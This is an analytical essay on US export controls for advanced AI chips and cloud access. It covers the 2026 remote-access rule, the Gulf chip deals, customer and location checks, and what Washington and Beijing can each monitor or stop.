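Chinese companies could still rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau previously did not count remote use of software as an export, and the same view applied to computing power rented through the cloud. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore import American chips legally and let a company in Beijing use them over the internet.

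The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts remote access to advanced chips. A company now needs a licence to send these chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get one.

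The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100, a widely used 2022 chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. That is about half as many chips as SK Telecom's group used to train its model, but far more than the 64 that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3. A Chinese company could therefore stay under the limit and still serve a large model to some customers abroad. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by spreading the work across several sites.

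The bureau also added a licence requirement for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it thinks the risk of diversion is high. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The requirement covers Indonesia and Malaysia even though both had signed trade agreements that limit how they regulate American technology. The bureau threatens import restrictions or tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

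To comply, data centres have to find out who ultimately owns their large customers. They may also need to know something about the customers' work, because the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. But the licence depends on the nationality of the company renting the chips and hardly at all on the model, so an American cloud company that serves a Chinese open-weight model to its own customers is probably unaffected.

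In the same rule, the bureau deleted an export category for the weights of advanced closed models, which the Biden administration had created but never enforced. American developers no longer have to consider that category when storing closed models in foreign data centres, but the June order showed that the department can stop a particular company by letter.

### The Gulf deals

On 23 November the Commerce Department (2026) announced that it would let Qatar have up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the country's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. The deal sets requirements for physical and remote access to the chips and for checking customers' identities, and the bureau will monitor compliance.

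The department said its earlier deals in the region had similar terms. In November 2025 it had let two companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The department did not mention testing models or reporting accidents in any of these announcements.

Because the chips arrive over several years, the department can enforce the terms by holding back the next shipment. This becomes less effective once the buyer has all the chips it wants. The department also needs Qatar's cooperation to inspect QAI's machines. But American companies run the other two-thirds of the chips, and American courts can reach their headquarters, staff and assets.

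### Customer checks and location checks

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that because of this difference the United States should prefer selling cloud services to selling chips, at least outside its closest allies. An American company that runs the data centre can check who its customers are, record how much computing power they use and cut them off, while a company that sells the chips loses "both visibility and control" when they cross the border. By IFP's count, American companies already operate more than a quarter of the AI data centres outside the United States.

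A cloud company's records of computing use reveal little about what a customer's model does. They may show that the customer rented 500 chips for a month, and an analyst might guess that it was training a model. To find out what the model did, the company would have to read the customer's data. IFP suggests that wary governments could use *confidential computing*, in which the hardware protects data even while processing it. That would reassure a foreign health ministry, but it would also stop the American operator from seeing the answers the ministry's model gave patients.

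In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report to the department any foreigners who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would cover what a model might be able to do, since it would still be in training.

Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it can produce. No signal can travel faster than light, or about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur within six milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 900 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. A smuggler cannot speed up the answer to make the chip seem closer. In December 2025 Nvidia said that it had built location software for its chips, which customers could choose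 to install. Someone in Beijing could still use a chip in Malaysia remotely, though, so customer checks are needed as well.

### Knowing who has access and knowing what a model does

Suppose a hospital group in the Gulf downloads an open-weight model, retrains it and runs it on licensed chips in a national data centre, and the model starts recommending the wrong doses of a drug. American records would contain no sign of the problem, because the chips would be where they should be, the customer would have passed its identity check, and no Chinese company would be involved. Officials in Washington would learn of it only if the hospital or a journalist reported it.

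American officials would be better placed if the hospital used a closed model on its developer's servers, because they could ask the developer for the logs or for help testing the same version. They would have these options because the developer is an American company, and it would make little difference who owns the chips.

| Instrument | What American officials can learn | What they can stop | What they can learn about the model |
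|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licence | The buyer, destination and stated use | The shipment | Only the stated use |
| November data-centre rule | Who owns a data centre's large customers | Large-scale rental to Chinese companies | Whether it is a recommendation system, if someone claims the exemption |
| Gulf deals | Who can reach the chips, in person or remotely | Later shipments | Nothing, under the terms announced |
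| Customer checks by an American cloud company | Identities and amount of computing used | A customer's access | Little, unless the company reads customers' data |
| Chip location check | Roughly where a chip is | Nothing by itself | Nothing |
| Closed model on its developer's servers | Users and their queries, if the developer provides the logs | The whole service | A great deal, if the developer helps with tests |

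States developed export controls to keep goods such as machine tools and missile parts away from hostile users, and for that it is enough to know who has them. With AI, knowing who has the system is not enough, because an approved customer can cause harm by accident and a model can cause harm without being misused.

### The argument that exports improve oversight

Some supporters of the programme expect benefits that go beyond sales. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that American standards for using and developing AI will spread along with the technology. For exports to improve oversight in this way, four claims have to be true:

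- Chinese companies would supply the buyers if American ones did not.
- Countries that adopt American AI will keep using it.
- Their continued use will give the United States leverage.
- The United States will use that leverage to improve oversight.

If each of the four claims is 70 percent likely, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 24 percent. The programme may still be worth having for its effect on jobs and trade, which doesn't depend on the last claim.

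### Would China supply these countries instead?

Huawei often won 5G contracts because no American company sold a rival package. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) reports that Alibaba and Huawei already market an "AI in a box" that combines Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud and trained models for customers with little technical experience.

China cannot yet repeat its telecom success with AI at the same scale, because it makes too few advanced chips. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, accept the comparison with 5G but think American AI can win on its merits in most of these markets. They worry that the AI exports programme will take credit for sales that companies would have made anyway. The first project officials promoted under the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally whose companies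 already buy from American suppliers.

The government can also lend far less than the industry plans to invest. IFP estimates that the two federal agencies most likely to finance the exports can lend about US$305 billion over six years, or roughly US$51 billion a year, which also has to cover energy, mining and everything else they support. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest US$650 billion in AI in 2026.

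The claim is therefore most plausible for poorer countries that need a modest system and a loan, and least plausible for a rich country that wants 100,000 chips. IFP recommends concentrating on countries such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. The Commerce Department filed the rule that made chips harder to export to Brazil and Indonesia on the same day it named the 33 packages.

### How long adoption lasts

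The argument that adoption will last rests on switching costs, so Winter-Levy and Tawil recommend that officials support uses where those costs are high. The Washington Examiner column adds that the governance assumptions in a system's original design tend to persist after everyone has forgotten the contract.

Yet customers do leave. France moved its national store of health data from Microsoft's cloud to a French provider after years of controversy over whether the American government could access the data, though the years it took suggest that leaving was hard. Changing AI models is easier than changing cloud providers. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about eight months, and a foreign buyer could switch to a Chinese model while keeping its American chips.

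Some projects may never attract enough users for anyone to depend on them. IFP cites a one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled, as an example of building beyond local demand. The difficulty for the programme, according to Winter-Levy and Tawil, is that the deals that need government help are also the most likely to lack a sustainable business case.

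An official American package can also make buyers more cautious. Many governments want American technology without looking dependent on Washington, and a federal brand makes the purchase easier for domestic critics to attack. Winter-Levy and Tawil propose letting foreign governments state what they need and choose among competing American bids. Buyers would then be less likely to be locked in to one vendor, but this would weaken the attachment the programme is meant to create.

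### Leverage over buyers, and buyers' hold on the machines

The United States has already exchanged chips for political commitments. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get the chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended using chips to bargain with countries that deal with both the United States and China, and offering favourable terms to partners such as India, Israel and Poland.

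It also warned that too much control would shut American companies out of large markets and slow the development of AI. Cutting off a country that owns its chips also takes time to have an effect, because the country loses access only to the next generation.

Host governments can gain leverage too, as in the obsolescing bargain, because a foreign company cannot move a finished data centre. A host could threaten the centre's power supply or permits. But the host would also lose the service if it followed through, so the threat would probably be credible only in a serious dispute.

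Another country might also attack the building. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. An attacker could hurt the United States without attacking US territory, and the outage would affect the host country too.

Theft could be worse than damage if the data centre stores a closed frontier model. Weights the size of Kimi K3's would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Encryption and good access controls make them much harder to copy, but a host's intelligence service has time and can recruit local staff. If the weights were stolen, the developer could no longer update, monitor or withdraw that copy. A supplier state that exports the computing power for a closed model could therefore lose the control it has while the model stays at home. Serving distant users from American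 data centres avoids that risk, but it gives foreign governments less of the local control they ask for.

### Would the United States use its leverage for oversight?

The most encouraging evidence is Anthropic's promise, when the June controls ended, to let officials test powerful models early. But that promise came from an American company, grew out of a dispute over one model's safeguards, and was not a condition of export.

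IFP proposed something closer to the claim. It wanted export packages to include "sovereign evaluations toolkits", hardware and software that a foreign government could use to test American models itself, and it suggested involving CAISI, the American testing body. A ministry could then check whether a model worked in its own language and obeyed local law. The department received this advice before it wrote its call for proposals, but did not require such tools. A consortium can still include them under the security layer if it expects buyers to want them.

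So far the United States has used its bargaining power mainly for other purposes. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule to keep Chinese companies from getting around chip controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). When the Commerce Department announced the Qatari deal, it mentioned a promised economic partnership of at least US$1.2 trillion. The recent trade agreements limit what foreign regulators can demand from American companies, which works against outside testing. Even the stricter conditions that Winter-Levy and Tawil want concern customer checks, cybersecurity and smuggling.

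This is the weakest of the four claims but the easiest for a government to make true. The department could require companies in the second phase to notify buyers of model updates, report serious accidents to both governments and let the buyer's own experts test the system. Companies would object to the cost, but a right to test might make a package more attractive to a wary foreign government and so help sales.

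### What Beijing can see and stop

Chinese companies export few AI chips. Where Huawei sells a complete system, its engineers may stay involved through maintenance and updates, much as they do in telecom. The Chinese government could ask Huawei for information or tell it to withdraw support. A customer that buys only the chips and runs them with its own staff would give China about as little information as Nvidia's independent customers give the United States.

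Chinese influence in AI has spread much further through published weights, which leave Beijing with almost no control after release. Beijing can order Moonshot to stop publishing new models, and perhaps to stop licensing Kimi K3 to large foreign cloud companies. But it cannot monitor or stop a copy of Alibaba's Qwen that a ministry in Egypt or Thailand runs on its own machines.

Chinese officials may still know a lot about a model before foreigners download it. Since August 2023, rules in mainland China have required a government security assessment for generative AI services that are offered to the public there and can influence public opinion. The assessment concentrates on content the authorities consider harmful, including political content, so officials may learn little from it about whether a model can help a hacker abroad. The rules don't apply to services offered only to foreigners.

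Beijing can learn more when foreigners use a Chinese developer's own website or app. DeepSeek, for example, stores its users' data in China, where the authorities can demand it.

Chinese law lets the government restrict exports of AI technology. In August 2020, while the United States was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China's commerce ministry added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that companies need permission to export. That gave Beijing a say in the sale of a service whose users were outside China. It could add advanced model weights to the same list.

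The talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 about limiting overseas access had produced no public ban by the end of that month. If Beijing did restrict the publication of weights, it would lose influence over foreign users if the companies withdrew from foreign markets. If they instead sold access from servers in China, Beijing would gain both the logs and the ability to cut foreign users off, as the United States did in June. Such a service would be less attractive to many of the governments that now choose Chinese models because they can keep a copy.
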